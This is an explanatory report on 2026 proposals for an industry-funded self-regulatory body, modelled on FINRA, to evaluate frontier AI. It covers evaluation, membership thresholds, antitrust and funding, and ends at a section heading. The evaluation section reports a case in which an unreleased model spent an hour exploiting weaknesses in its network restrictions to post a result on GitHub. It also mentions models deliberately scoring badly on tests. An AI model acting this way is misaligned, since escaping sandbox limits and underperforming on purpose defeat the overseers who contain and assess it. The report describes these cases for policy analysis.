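# Industry-Funded Self-Regulatory Organisations and the Independent Evaluation of Frontier AI

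## What a self-regulatory organisation is, and why one was proposed for frontier AI

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. In 2026, proposals for an SRO for frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time) came from Google, from Demis Hassabis, who runs its DeepMind laboratory, and, according to press reports, from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The SRO would set safety standards for new models and check the models before release. Frontier developers, the companies that build these models, would pay for it.

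Firms in an industry must belong to its self-regulatory organisation (SRO) and they fund it, but a supervising government agency has the final say over what it does. Mark Thomas (2026) bases his definition of an SRO on these three features in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. He says they produce rules that bind members with the force of law, enforcement by the SRO itself, and a right of appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

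A self-regulatory organisation without compulsory membership or a supervising agency is just a trade association. The Frontier Model Forum, through which the large developers coordinate their work on risk, is the closest thing the AI industry has to a self-regulatory organisation. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, counted every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI among its members. But members can leave, and no agency approves or overturns the Forum's decisions. A voluntary standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, has even less power over firms. It publishes specifications that firms may adopt or ignore, and these are binding only where a statute or contract incorporates them.

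A government regulator can compel firms to comply and has the final say, but unlike an SRO, it is part of the state, with civil servants for staff and, usually, a budget that passes through Congress. Industry funding alone does not make a body an SRO, since some government agencies also live on fees from the firms they regulate. The definition is worth keeping strict because advocates of the idea sometimes apply it loosely. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) includes the American Medical Association in its list of precedents, even though membership is voluntary for doctors.

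### Origins in securities regulation

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 and gave it authority over the stock exchanges, which already had rules and disciplined their own members. Nothing comparable existed in the over-the-counter market, where thousands of dealers across the country traded with one another and with the public outside any exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of these dealers register with the SEC, write rules of conduct and punish members who broke them. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year.

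The Senate committee that handled the bill considered having the SEC police the dealers directly, but thought this would require a much larger agency, many more branch offices and a lot of public money. Dealers also knew the industry's practices better than officials in Washington did, and an association could punish conduct that was unethical but legal. The NASD thus supplied expertise and reach that the SEC lacked. The government kept its own powers in reserve, which William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, compared to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

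NASD membership was voluntary at first. The Act let members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, which made staying out expensive, and most sizeable firms joined. Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all dealers who did business with the public until 1983, so on the strict definition the NASD was an incomplete SRO for more than forty years. The best-known AI proposal as of 2026 also starts with voluntary participation.

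The New York Stock Exchange meanwhile regulated its own members, so a large firm that belonged to both bodies had to follow two rulebooks and deal with two sets of inspectors. In July 2007 the NASD took over the exchange's member regulation, enforcement and arbitration, and the combined body took the name FINRA. Broker-dealers have nowhere else to register, and by Thomas's figures FINRA now governs more than 3,000 of them with a budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees.

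Advocates of an AI SRO see the same shortage of expertise in government today. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of the most capable models or judging whether developers have done enough about them (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

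### What it means to evaluate a frontier model

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. To test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, testers build a closed network with known weaknesses, give the model the tools a hacker would use, and set it a target. They run the attempt many times, count how often the model succeeds, and compare the count with a threshold, ideally fixed beforehand, above which the developer is supposed to add safeguards or withhold the model. In biology, the test may be a set of laboratory problems that specialists often get wrong, or a comparison of how far beginners get with and without the model's help.

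Those tests measure capability. Others check whether a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, for instance by deceiving its users or working around a restriction. A third kind tests the safeguards by trying to talk the model into helping with something it should refuse. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks for tests of cyber and biological capabilities, as well as tests for deception and for attempts to get past safety guardrails.

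The result of an evaluation depends heavily on how much effort the testers put in. A model that fails a hacking task in ten attempts may succeed in a thousand, or with better tools, or once the testers have disabled its refusals. Finding a dangerous capability therefore shows that the model has it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

Tests can also miss risks that nobody thought to look for. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company was using an unreleased model internally and had cut it off from the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, one of which named the website GitHub. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in these restrictions, and posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured this sort of risk,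 which arises when a model works alone on a long task. The company paused deployment of the model and built new safeguards.

Developers do most of the evaluation themselves and usually publish the results in a document that accompanies the model. Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, also test some models, often before release. Both have depended largely on access that developers gave voluntarily. Non-profits do further testing, including METR, which studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Developers also hire contractors to attack models or supply specialist knowledge.

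CAISI's position in 2026 was shaky. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn adds that the administration had replaced its original choice for the post, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, one of the leading developers. If a government rules out people from the industry, it has few other candidates who know how to test these systems.

A developer that tests its own model decides what to test, how hard to push and what to publish, and it loses customers with each week of delay. Thomas points to two signs of this pressure: OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing before release, and Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Paying an outside evaluator solves only part of the problem, because the developer still picks the evaluator, controls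 how much of the model the evaluator sees and for how long, and can hire someone else next time. The published results may still be accurate, but readers outside the company have trouble telling whether a reassuring result came from a thorough test or a thin one.

An AI SRO, funded by all the developers, would choose the tests and testers instead of leaving that choice to each developer. The industry would still pay for testing, but the money would no longer come from a single company waiting for its model to be cleared.

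### How the idea spread in 2026

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, published his first article on 29 April. He argued that a developer that invests more in safety than its competitors releases later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. It would not face this disadvantage if every developer had to meet the same standard. He proposed that Congress create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk must submit the results of further safety tests before release. If it releases the model without submitting them, the SRO can suspend the model and impose fines.

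Officials in Washington were moving in the same direction for other reasons. The cyber capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed them, and in April Bessent called bank chiefs and the chairman of the Federal Reserve to a meeting about the model, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. The White House prepared an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, President Trump scrapped it in May after a last-minute call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises him on technology. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then persuaded Trump to sign a slimmer version.

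That order, issued on 2 June, directed the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse within 30 days where government and industry would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It also outlined early government access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national-security fields, and Google urged developers to provide that access. Eastland and Cook, reporting for Bloomberg, describe the arrangement as a light, voluntary review system.

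At a hearing the next day, Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that the order was a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that only the clearinghouse deadline had changed, from 90 days to 30 (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the report that the review was scrapped, unless he was comparing the order with a later draft.

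The voluntary approach ended within the month. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from the company's best models, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 offline. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that negotiations over their return took two and a half weeks, with no established rules or protocol to guide either side. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first, and released it to the public in July after testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies complained that the measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

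This episode probably built more support for an SRO than any article did. Developers can plan around a strict rule, but not around an order that officials impose overnight and lift when they are satisfied, on grounds that nobody wrote down in advance. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown had been "a bit of a wake-up call".

Google's paper, published on 25 June, called its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) and linked to Thomas's April article. Google wanted to begin with procedural audits, in which an independent auditor checks once a year whether a developer has followed its own published safety process. Substantive audits, which measure the models against an outside standard, would follow once such standards exist. OpenAI and Anthropic also published frameworks for federal regulation that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government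 agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models.

Hassabis followed on 14 July with a personal essay. He proposed that developers at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of sale in the United States. He also wanted the new body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger warranted one, and he told Axios that he hoped it would be operating before the end of the year. The incentive he offered for joining early was prestige, since testing would mark a company as important. The NASD could offer dealer discounts when its own membership was voluntary, which gave businesses a stronger reason to join.

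Three days later, Eastland and Cook reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan inside the administration and that Wiles was reviewing it, though Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to please both Wall Street firms that feared AI-driven cyberattacks and technology companies tired of improvised restrictions. A strong new Chinese model, Kimi K3, had just caused AI-related shares to fall, and officials were hurrying to give the industry some clarity.

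| Proposal | Supervisor | Voluntary or compulsory start | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, 29 April | A new agency that draws on CAISI's expertise | Compulsory, by Act of Congress | Google linked to it and took up the form |
| Google, 25 June | Left open; Commerce, Treasury and Energy as candidates | Membership for every company with a frontier model; light procedural checks first | Thomas welcomed the form but found enforcement undeveloped in all the proposals |
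| Hassabis, 14 July | Federal oversight, no agency named | Voluntary, then compulsory once the tests prove reliable | Praise from rival chief executives; criticism from Yoshua Bengio and industry analysts |
| Treasury plan, 17 July | The SEC | Not known | Stalled by late August |

Hassabis's proposal received an unusually warm response for this industry. Kahn lists endorsements from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal "thoughtful", and Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion. Even Sacks, who generally opposes anything like licensing, saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but demanded a precise roadmap to a compulsory system, plus independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Carmi Levy, a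 technology analyst, dismissed the proposal as a "self-serving roadmap". It was easy for chief executives to praise the proposal in general terms, because Hassabis had left open most of what a developer would want to dispute, including who would supervise the body and what it could do to a company that failed.

Under the Treasury plan, the SEC would supervise the SRO. The SEC has the longest experience of this work, but Congress has also provided for SROs in futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, each under a different agency. Kahn is therefore mistaken when he explains the choice by saying that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to oversee SROs. The SEC has no staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and Thomas adds that it lacks the security clearances for tests of cyber and biological threats. He preferred to build the supervisor out of CAISI.

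### What became of the Treasury plan

In late July the plan looked close to adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on the 23rd, said that industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA. Officials drafted an executive order for an AI SRO and circulated it internally. The order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cites two people who had viewed a draft.

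Hindustan Times reported in mid-September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Musk had spoken to Trump about their concerns with "one plan for an industry-funded regulator" and had succeeded in stalling it. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not identify the plan as the Treasury's, but the description fits and no other plan of the kind has come to light. Musk's involvement seems inconsistent with his praise in July, but that praise was for Hassabis's outline, which was less specific than a draft order putting the SEC in charge.

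Bessent had changed his emphasis by then. On 15 September he told a House committee that the large developers must not achieve "regulatory capture", in which companies steer their own regulator, and that the best guarantee of safety was to hold developers liable for what they build. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he also told the committee the administration had spent six months on a framework for AI. Neither report of the hearing describes him defending an SRO.

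The administration instead obtained a voluntary accord from leading technology companies at the end of September. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said that the group had 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, so its recommendations are due in early 2027. Clayton has experience of supervising FINRA because he chaired the SEC in Trump's first term. But when he took the new job, he warned about the risk of not being first, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The force's early business was how existing liability law applies to AI companies, according to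 the summary in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

No public report up to late November 2026 says that Trump signed the draft order, that anyone revived it, or that the administration formally dropped it. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI requirements, still describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and says the mandatory proposals in Congress are not yet law. Hassabis's year-end target looks unlikely to be met. Thomas thinks an executive order could have created only part of the structure anyway, because compulsory membership and binding rules need a statute. In his view, the president could sponsor a voluntary forerunner without Congress under the Defense Production Act, which lets companies cooperate for national defence without antitrust liability.

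### The case for the form and the case against it

Much of the argument for an SRO concerns staff and money. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far more than any civil-service pay scale allows. An SRO could pay that. It could also borrow staff from the developers to help draft rules, and they would bring knowledge about training and testing that companies keep to themselves. A compulsory levy on the industry would fund the SRO, so its budget would not depend on annual appropriations from Congress.

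The other main argument for a self-regulatory organisation is that it can change its rules quickly. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect immediately, though the public can comment on them and the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Thomas says that completely rewriting a rule often takes a few months. AI tests can go out of date within a year, so a rulebook that needed an Act of Congress for each revision would always be behind. More recently, Thomas has also argued that a private body would be more independent of the president. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but he could not dismiss a private body's board.

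Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages, but says it never does in practice. Congress has not granted the whole package, but it has granted parts of it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by levies on those banks and sets its own pay scales, though its salaries are nowhere near $1 million. The case for an SRO is therefore partly a judgement about what Congress is willing to pass.

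The main objection is capture. FINRA's critics, several of whom Kahn cites, say that it goes easy on the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of putting brokers ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms, although SLCG judged that at least 13 deserved it. SLCG is not neutral, because it works for securities litigation firms, but FINRA's failure to label any firm still needs explaining.

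The second objection is about accountability, because an SRO wields public power but the public does not elect its board. Thomas, who favours SROs, acknowledges complaints that FINRA is not transparent enough, that it has a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects, and that people under investigation lack protections like those of the Fifth Amendment. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Graham Steele (2026) argues from the record of financial regulation that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

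FINRA's model may not fit frontier AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI SRO might have a dozen, each rich and famous enough to complain directly to the president. Thomas also sees an advantage in the small number, because a frontier developer cannot hide as a fraudster can among thousands of brokers. Most of FINRA's rules concern how people treat customers and keep records, which an inspector can check against documents. An AI SRO would have to judge what a model might do in the hands of millions of users, and the science for that is young. A broker's misconduct also tends to cause a loss that somebody can repay. The NASD and FINRA improved through decades of scandals and reforms, and a body that guards against catastrophes may not get the chance to learn that way.

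## Membership: who must join and what keeps them in

A broker-dealer that loses its FINRA membership can no longer trade with the public. Section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act (*Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* in the U.S. Code) forbids registered firms to deal in nearly all securities unless they belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only such association for ordinary broker-dealers. A firm need not join if it trades only on an exchange to which it belongs, and the SEC may grant exemptions. For all other firms, SEC registration has no effect until they join FINRA.

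Expulsion therefore ends a firm's securities business. FINRA seldom expels firms; its *Key Statistics* show 19 expulsions from 2020 to 2024. But the possibility makes smaller penalties easier to enforce, since a firm that refuses to pay a fine or open its books risks losing its membership. However, an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through an expedited procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.

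AI developers have no equivalent licence to lose. Congress would have to create one by forbidding companies to release a covered model unless they belong to the SRO. That ban would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, like the OpenAI model that got around its network restrictions. Thomas would require internal models to pass safety tests too. That requirement would be harder to enforce, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when it uses one internally.

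### What changes with only a few members

FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, of which 2,832 were small, 197 mid-size and 155 large, according to *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot* by FINRA's chief economist, Sokobin (2026). The large firms do most of the business. InvestmentNews' *FINRA snapshot shows concentration in largest firms, coastal states* reports that at the end of 2024 they employed about 82% of registered representatives, while small firms employed just over 9%. If FINRA expels a typical member, the firm's customers find another broker, with little effect on the market.

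An AI SRO might start with five or six members. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists six corporate signatories to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker. Expelling a leading developer would cut off its customers, including businesses that had built on its models, and send much of its revenue to the other members. The developer would know this and expect the White House to step in first. A threat to block one model until its developer fixes a fault is more credible, because the company can keep selling its older models. FINRA probably faces the same difficulty with its largest firms, but most of its members are not in that position.

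In an SRO with only five developers, every member also knows which company a proposed rule will hurt, whereas a rule for thousands of brokers burdens a whole class of firms. For example, if the SRO required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, nobody could publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but developers that keep their weights private would lose nothing.

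Thomas sees an advantage here because compliance costs differ between developers, so some member will always gain from enforcing a particular rule, and because members want their rivals scrutinised. But "always" is too strong, since a handful of companies that meet regularly can also learn not to scrutinise one another, and they would all benefit from a test that everybody passes.

The most serious problem is a company that refuses to join. If one of five developers stays out of a voluntary scheme, it can release models while the others wait for their test results, which gives the others a reason to leave. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers in this position in July, when their leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but none could slow down alone without losing ground to rivals. Experts cited by Fortune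 (2026) say developers want government-backed rules partly so that someone can verify that their rivals have slowed down.

The developers are nevertheless preparing to go ahead without the government. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Under this plan, SAFA would have no supervisor and could not compel anyone to join, so it would not be an SRO on the strict definition.

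Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta was one of six companies that signed the White House accord, which carries no penalties. Only three companies are planning SAFA.

A statute would bind a company like Meta, but until Congress passes one, a developer that wants to stay out can lobby against the whole scheme, as Zuckerberg reportedly did when the draft executive order stalled.

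### Where to draw the line

A membership rule needs a test for which companies count as frontier developers. The 2026 proposals use tests that measure different things, and they assign different bodies to revise them. Anthropic wrote its test for a regime run by a government agency, but it would work equally well as a condition of membership.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who revises the test |
|---|---|---|
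| Thomas | Any entity with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations, plus companies plainly structured to evade the rules | The supervisor, with advice from the SRO |
| Google | At first, developers of models at the 10^26 level; later, developers whose models can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the SRO |
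| Hassabis | Developers whose models reach set scores on a group of benchmarks | The SRO |
| Anthropic (2026) | Developers that train models on more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | A government agency, at least once a year |

The operations in these tests are the additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters (the values training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. This is just below a 10^26 threshold, so its developer would not have to join. If the developer trained the model on another 4 trillion tokens, it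 would have to join, although the model would hardly be more dangerous.

Training compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A compute threshold covers a very large model with no ability in biology or hacking, but misses a small one that specialises in either, or one that needed little compute because it learned from the outputs of a bigger model. These errors grow as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in a little over three years. Google concedes that a compute threshold alone is both too broad and too narrow and, like Thomas, wants one only until a test of capabilities is ready.

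Benchmarks come closer to measuring what concerns the SRO, but someone has to run them on models whose developers have not yet joined. A developer that wanted to avoid membership could also make its model score badly on purpose. The prestige Hassabis offers might attract a start-up looking for investors, but Meta does not need the SRO to establish its importance.

Another problem with his version is that the thresholds would keep pace with AI capabilities, so a model that counts as frontier this year could fall below them next year while remaining just as able to help someone make a pathogen. Google's later test avoids this because it depends on whether a model can do specific dangerous things, regardless of how many better models exist.

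Anthropic's financial conditions exempt small companies, including those with dangerous models. A developer with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt, whatever its model could do. A large company that spends billions on AI for advertising would be covered once it trained a single unremarkable model above 10^25 operations. The financial thresholds are a matter of judgement. An earlier Anthropic proposal gave $100 million in revenue as an example, a fifth of the later figure.

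All of these tests will need revising before long, so it matters who revises them. Thomas would have the supervisor do it, because membership determines both who bears the cost of the rules and who votes on them. Existing members could set the threshold low to impose costs on a challenger, or adjust it to exclude a company whose vote they don't want. The Cato Institute would also leave the decision to government, specifically to CAISI. Hassabis's body would set its own thresholds. So would SAFA, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Members understand the technology best and should advise, but they should not decide which of their competitors has to join.

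### Foreign and open-weight models

An American SRO cannot inspect a laboratory in Beijing. Hassabis would apply his framework to frontier models from any country, open or closed, but TechCentral, a South African technology site, points out that he does not explain how the body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models.

Thomas would put the duty on companies within reach of American law. For a foreign model whose weights are private, the statute would bar cloud hosts, resellers and deployers (companies that build the model into a product or service) from offering access until the SRO had certified the version they meant to supply. The foreign developer would have to meet the SRO's rules but would have no vote on them. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write rules for the American market, and that foreign staff could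 not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. Foreign companies already list shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

Open-weight models need a different arrangement, because their developers may have no American customers to lose. Thomas proposes that the supervisor keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense, so that deployers don't each have to repeat the work. If a model failed, the submitter could propose a remedy and pay for another test. Companies could deploy only registered models, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not retrained them to weaken the safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

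This would work best on large businesses, which use well-known cloud providers and have lawyers. An individual or small company can get around it by reaching a foreign service through a connection that hides their location, or by downloading the weights and running the model on their own machines. The declaration about retraining is hard to check, since retraining can happen in private and leave no obvious trace in the finished product.

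Thomas accepts that no scheme can fully solve this, but replies that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. He is probably right about the volume, but the claim about risk is more doubtful, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon is unlikely to ask through a corporate account.

The SRO also can't correct its mistakes once a model's weights are public. No authority can then recall or pause the model, as TechCentral notes, so only a test before release can prevent harm. American developers could be required to wait for that test. For Chinese developers, Google's longer-term answer is reciprocity, where other countries accept the SRO's verification of American models. Thomas describes a two-way version, with each country testing its own companies. This would require each government to trust the other's tests, which is hard to imagine between the United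 States and China at present.

### Antitrust

Members of an SRO would agree with their competitors on when each may sell a product. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification.

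A joint pause in development looks much like an agreement to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until the developer has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract, a court might hold it illegal per se. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement.

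A public-safety defence might fail. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition led to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI developers more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a company would still face years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue whatever the federal government had promised.

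A shared release test carries less risk than a pause, because any developer can pass it and keep selling. The risk grows if the test takes months, or if the members design it so that a particular rival fails.

Uncertainty about antitrust law may already be affecting safety work. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis of a joint evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic conducted in 2025. The two companies tested only publicly released models, and the analysis suggests that antitrust concerns may discourage similar work on unreleased ones. Companies can ask the government for advance guidance, but Just Security reports that answers often take months.

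Stock exchanges faced this problem before AI developers did, and the Supreme Court has tended to protect conduct that the SEC closely supervised. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to Harold Silver, a nonmember dealer in Texas, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Court let the antitrust claim succeed. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), small investors challenged the fixed commissions that exchange members charged. Price-fixing is normally the clearest antitrust violation, but the Court held the exchange immune because the SEC had authority over the rates and had actively used it.

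The Court went further in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), barring an antitrust suit by investors who accused leading investment banks of conspiring to inflate the price of newly issued shares. It reasoned that the SEC already regulated this activity and that courts hearing antitrust suits might draw the line between lawful and unlawful cooperation differently. The Court barred the suit even though it assumed that the SEC had disapproved of the conduct and would continue to do so.

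By this reasoning, SAFA would have no special protection, since no agency would supervise it. An AI SRO would have a better claim if its supervisor reviewed each rule, but the companies would find out whether a court agreed only if someone sued them. Thomas therefore wants Congress to write an explicit exception for safety coordination. The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) includes an antitrust exemption, but its definition of unauthorised access concerns stolen weights, copied capabilities and sabotage, which are quite different from an agreement on when to release a model.

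Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with anyone. The same reasoning favours having the supervisor, rather than the members, order any slowdown of the kind Hassabis has in mind.

Until Congress acts, the Defense Production Act agreement that Thomas suggests would protect developers while they wrote testing guidelines and submitted them to CAISI for approval. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the approved standards. This would give developers a reason to take part, but a company that did not need federal contracts could still refuse.

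### Whether membership would keep newcomers out

Critics worry that an SRO would protect the companies that founded it. A newcomer would have to pay its share of the costs, hire compliance staff and wait for tests, under rules its established rivals had written. Hassabis answers that models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Thomas adds that the cost of taking part is small compared with the cost of the computing power to train a frontier model.

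These replies answer most of the financial part of the objection, since a company that can afford 10^26 operations can afford a compliance department. Delay is a bigger problem. A 30-day wait does little harm to a company with a dozen other products, but a start-up may have only one model to sell and be about to run out of money. The SRO could reduce this difference by setting a deadline for its own decisions and testing new members' models first.

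Securities regulation offers only limited reassurance that compulsory membership won't keep new firms out. Sokobin counts 98 firms that joined FINRA and 163 that left. All the new members were small, so compulsory membership has not closed the market, but he also lists regulatory costs among the likely reasons the industry is becoming more concentrated. The comparison with AI is limited too, because starting a brokerage costs far less than training a frontier model, and there are few frontier developers more because computing power is expensive than because of any rule.

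Rules that suit the way incumbents do business threaten newcomers more than fees do. 李 reports fears that SAFA could become this kind of barrier, and that open-weight developers in particular would struggle to take part in writing its standards. An exemption for small companies does not help a challenger that has just outgrown it. That company would have to follow rules its competitors had already written, perhaps without its kind of product in mind.

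## Funding: who pays, how much, and what payment buys

A broker-dealer that has to join FINRA also has to pay it fees, which FINRA sets by formulas that apply to every member. A firm therefore can't offer extra money for a lenient inspection or switch to another regulator. Advocates of an AI SRO want to copy this arrangement. Much of their case rests on the idea that industry money stops corrupting the people who check the industry once no single company controls the payment.

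### Where FINRA's money comes from

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists operating revenue of $1,663 million for 2025, after $150 million in rebates to members. Regulatory levies brought in 60% of this, fees for particular services 23%, and contract work, mostly for other regulators, 17%. These totals include subsidiaries, one of which runs the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of American stock and options trades. The *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) lists a smaller operating budget of $1,224 million for FINRA itself in 2026.

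Most of FINRA's money comes from three levies. The gross income assessment is an annual charge on a firm's revenue in the previous year. The trading activity fee is a tiny charge on each share, option or bond the firm sells. The personnel assessment is an annual charge for each registered person, meaning an employee licensed to do securities business. In a notice in the Federal Register (2024), FINRA justifies these levies on the grounds that the cost of regulating a firm depends on its size, how much it trades and how many registered people it has.

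Income from trading fees is hard to predict. *FINRA Just Made Trading Fees Vanish for Q4* (Gayed, 2026) reports that FINRA expected its trading activity fee to raise $438.6 million in 2026, then set the fee to zero from October to December because trading had far exceeded forecasts. FINRA estimates that the three-month suspension will cost it about $160 million. At that rate, the fee would raise $640 million over a full year, about 46% more than budgeted. Large firms gain most from the suspension, since the top third of firms pay about 98% of the fee and the bottom third pay 0.1%.

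Under FINRA's *Section 1 — Member Regulatory Fees*, a firm with revenue above $25 million pays a gross income assessment equal to this year's formula amount or the average of that amount and its last two assessments, whichever is greater. This rule makes the assessment steadier, so FINRA's income falls more slowly when the market falls.

FINRA charges fees for services such as licensing exams, arbitration between investors and brokers, and reviews of advertisements. The general exam that stockbrokers take costs $395. Exchanges such as Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange pay FINRA under contract to watch their markets for manipulation and to investigate suspicious trades.

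FINRA also has a reserve of about $2.3 billion, which it built mainly by selling its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. Investment returns accounted for $222 million of FINRA's $253 million net income in 2025. An AI SRO would start with no comparable asset to sell, so it would depend much more on each year's levy.

### One firm's bill

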